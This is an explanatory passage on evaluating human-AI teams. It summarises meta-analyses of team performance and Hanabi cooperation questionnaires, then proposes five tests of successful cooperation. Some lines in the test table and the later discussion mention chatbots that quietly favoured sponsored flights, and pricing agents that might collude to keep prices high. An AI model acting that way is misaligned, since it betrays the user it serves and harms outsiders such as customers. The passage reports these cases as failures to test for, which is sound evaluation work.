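*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the team beat the better partner by 0.46 when the person was stronger than the AI, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell when to ignore advice, while people who are weaker at it override good advice and accept bad advice.

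Later evidence shows the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated follow-up by the same researchers, covers newer systems, including generative AI. Teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results. They fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52) across the 171 results that allowed this comparison. Most of the results therefore can't show whether the AI would have done better alone.

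The studies vary so much that neither average predicts how a particular team will do. The method may also set the standard slightly too high. In a small experiment, luck helps determine whether the person or the AI scores higher, so the higher score tends to overstate that partner's ability.

Failing the stricter test isn't always a reason to remove the person. She may have to answer for the decision, or need the practice to handle cases the agent can't. But her involvement then needs a justification other than accuracy.

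### Asking people how it went

Scores can't show whether people found an agent easy to work with. *Measuring Successful Cooperation* introduces two questionnaires for this, tested in three studies with 409 people. One measures how cooperative a partner seems, with statements such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve". The other measures the sense of being a team, including the person's own contribution and the partner's.

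In the first study, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a program with rules drawn from human play, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the person's cooperativeness at 4.1 on average, the rule-based program's at 3.7 and the trained agent's at 2.4. On the team questionnaire, the scores of the person and the rule-based program didn't differ significantly. The researchers expected this order, but just before they answered, participants learned whether each partner was a person or an agent, which may have raised the human partner's ratings.

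The questionnaires are weakest at measuring the person's own contribution. Participants rated it at 4.5, 4.7 and 4.6 with the three partners, though their ratings of the partners varied widely. They may have tried equally hard each time, or they may have seen themselves as good teammates whatever happened. The researchers also dropped a statement about whether the partner noticed that the two had "different approaches to achieving the goal", partly because participants were unsure how to answer it. That is unfortunate, because partners who share a goal often disagree about how to reach it.

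The other two studies covered a fact-checking chatbot and a route planner for electric cars. None of the three linked the ratings to objective success, so a high rating shows that people felt they were cooperating, not that the result was good.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models* looked for measurements of an agent that predict how people will rate it. With the random agent left out, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.20 with the team's score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Their correlation with cross-play scores in the mixed pool was 0.05, which could easily be chance. The best predictor, at 0.33, was how strongly one player's move was linked to the next player's.

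Participants could also press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent had played a card, the agent had enough information to rule the card out. Obvious blunders therefore seem to greatly reduce people's goodwill towards an agent, even when they barely affect the score.

The exact correlations should be treated with caution because they are based on only seven agents, excluding the random one. The paper also estimates that a one-percentage-point increase in how often an agent discards a card known to be playable is associated with a 9-point drop on a 35-point rating scale. None of those seven agents did this on more than about 0.5% of moves, so the estimate extends beyond the data.

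### Five tests of success

No single number covers everything that can go wrong, but five tests cover most of it.

| Test | How to check it | Why an easier check isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works with strangers | Pair it with people it hasn't met, in settings it hasn't practised | Many self-play agents do well with copies of themselves and fail with anyone else |
| The team beats either partner alone | Score the person, the agent and the team on the same tasks | Teams usually beat the person but not the better partner |
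| The person can understand and overrule the agent | Slip in some wrong actions and count how many she catches and corrects | Volunteers in Project Deal didn't seem to notice when a weaker agent got them worse prices |
| The agent serves its principal when interests diverge | Repeat a request with and without a sponsor, and against a hostile counterpart | Chatbots favoured sponsored flights without saying anything false about them |
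| The team doesn't gain at outsiders' expense | Count what other people gain and lose | Two shops that keep prices high cooperate well by their own measure |

An agent can pass one test of cooperation without having been given another. For example, the agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with varied partners in varied kitchens did well with people it had never met. But they compared it with other agents, so their study doesn't show whether the team did better than the agent working alone.

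The last test should apply only to gains that come from deceiving outsiders or from breaking a rule they rely on, such as the ban on price-fixing. When an agent books a traveller the last cheap seat, someone else goes without it, but nobody would call that a failure of cooperation.

### Which tests pull against each other?

Working well with strangers can conflict with getting the best results with a regular partner. In the lever game, strangers do best by choosing the lever worth 0.9, while partners who have agreed on another lever get 1. An agent could start with conventions that anyone would understand and later develop a private shorthand with its regular user. Researchers would then have to test it at the first meeting and again after some months.

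The team's score can also conflict with the person's power to overrule the agent. If the agent is better than she is at every kind of claim and she can't spot its errors, her corrections lower the score on average. A developer who looked only at the team's score would make corrections difficult or leave her out.

Strong play can be hard to understand because a move that helps ten turns later may look like a blunder now. An agent that seems to blunder loses its partner's goodwill. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models* suggests either training agents to avoid such moves or explaining the reasoning beforehand. Avoiding them gives up points, while explaining them takes the person's time.

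The sharpest conflict is between the fourth test, loyalty, and the fifth, the interests of outsiders. A pricing agent may serve a shopkeeper best by colluding with the shop next door to keep prices high, which would harm their customers.

Adding the five results into one score would hide these conflicts, because an agent could make up for deceiving its user by serving more soup. It is safer to set a minimum for the last three tests and compare team scores only among agents that meet it. The minimum should depend on the work, since a supervisor can miss some errors by an agent that sorts photographs but needs to catch nearly all errors by one that sends payments.
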